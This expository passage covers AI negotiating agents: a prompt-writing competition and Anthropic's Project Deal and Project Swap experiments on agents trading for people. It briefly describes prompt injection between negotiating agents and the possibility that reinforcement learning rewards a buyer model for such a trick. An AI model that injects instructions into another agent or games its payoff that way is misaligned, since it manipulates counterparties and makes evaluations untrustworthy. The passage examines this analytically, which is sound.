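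*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on an international competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. Established principles of human negotiation still mattered, but so did methods specific to AI, such as having the model reason step by step and prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains text meant to act as an instruction to the other. The winning entry combined ordinary negotiation preparation with AI-specific methods.

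Prompt injection is an extreme case of exploiting a model's habits, because the same text would mean little to a human seller. People wrote these prompts, but RL could in principle reinforce a similar message if the buyer model happened to produce one and it worked. The buyer's high payoff against a model would then not be evidence that it can persuade anyone. Testing the buyer against several unrelated models would help expose such a trick, unless they all shared the weakness.

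In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents negotiated for real people in small markets. Participants told the company's Claude model what they wanted to trade, their asking prices and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then haggled in four parallel markets on the messaging service Slack. Two markets used only Claude Opus, and two mixed it with Claude Haiku, a smaller model. Afterwards the participants met to exchange their items.

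In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each employee chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, and an agent then tried to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic re-ran the trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

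That result comes from general-purpose models, so it doesn't show that training a model to bargain would help. It may also depend on which instructions the company tried. In the experiment by Luca and colleagues, telling buyers to be angry almost eliminated their deals.

The agents in *Project Swap* also had to work out their person's tastes from a five-minute conversation, whereas the trained bargainers in the price experiments were given the exact value of a deal in the prompt. When an agent and its person each ranked ten books, they agreed on the order of 61% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.
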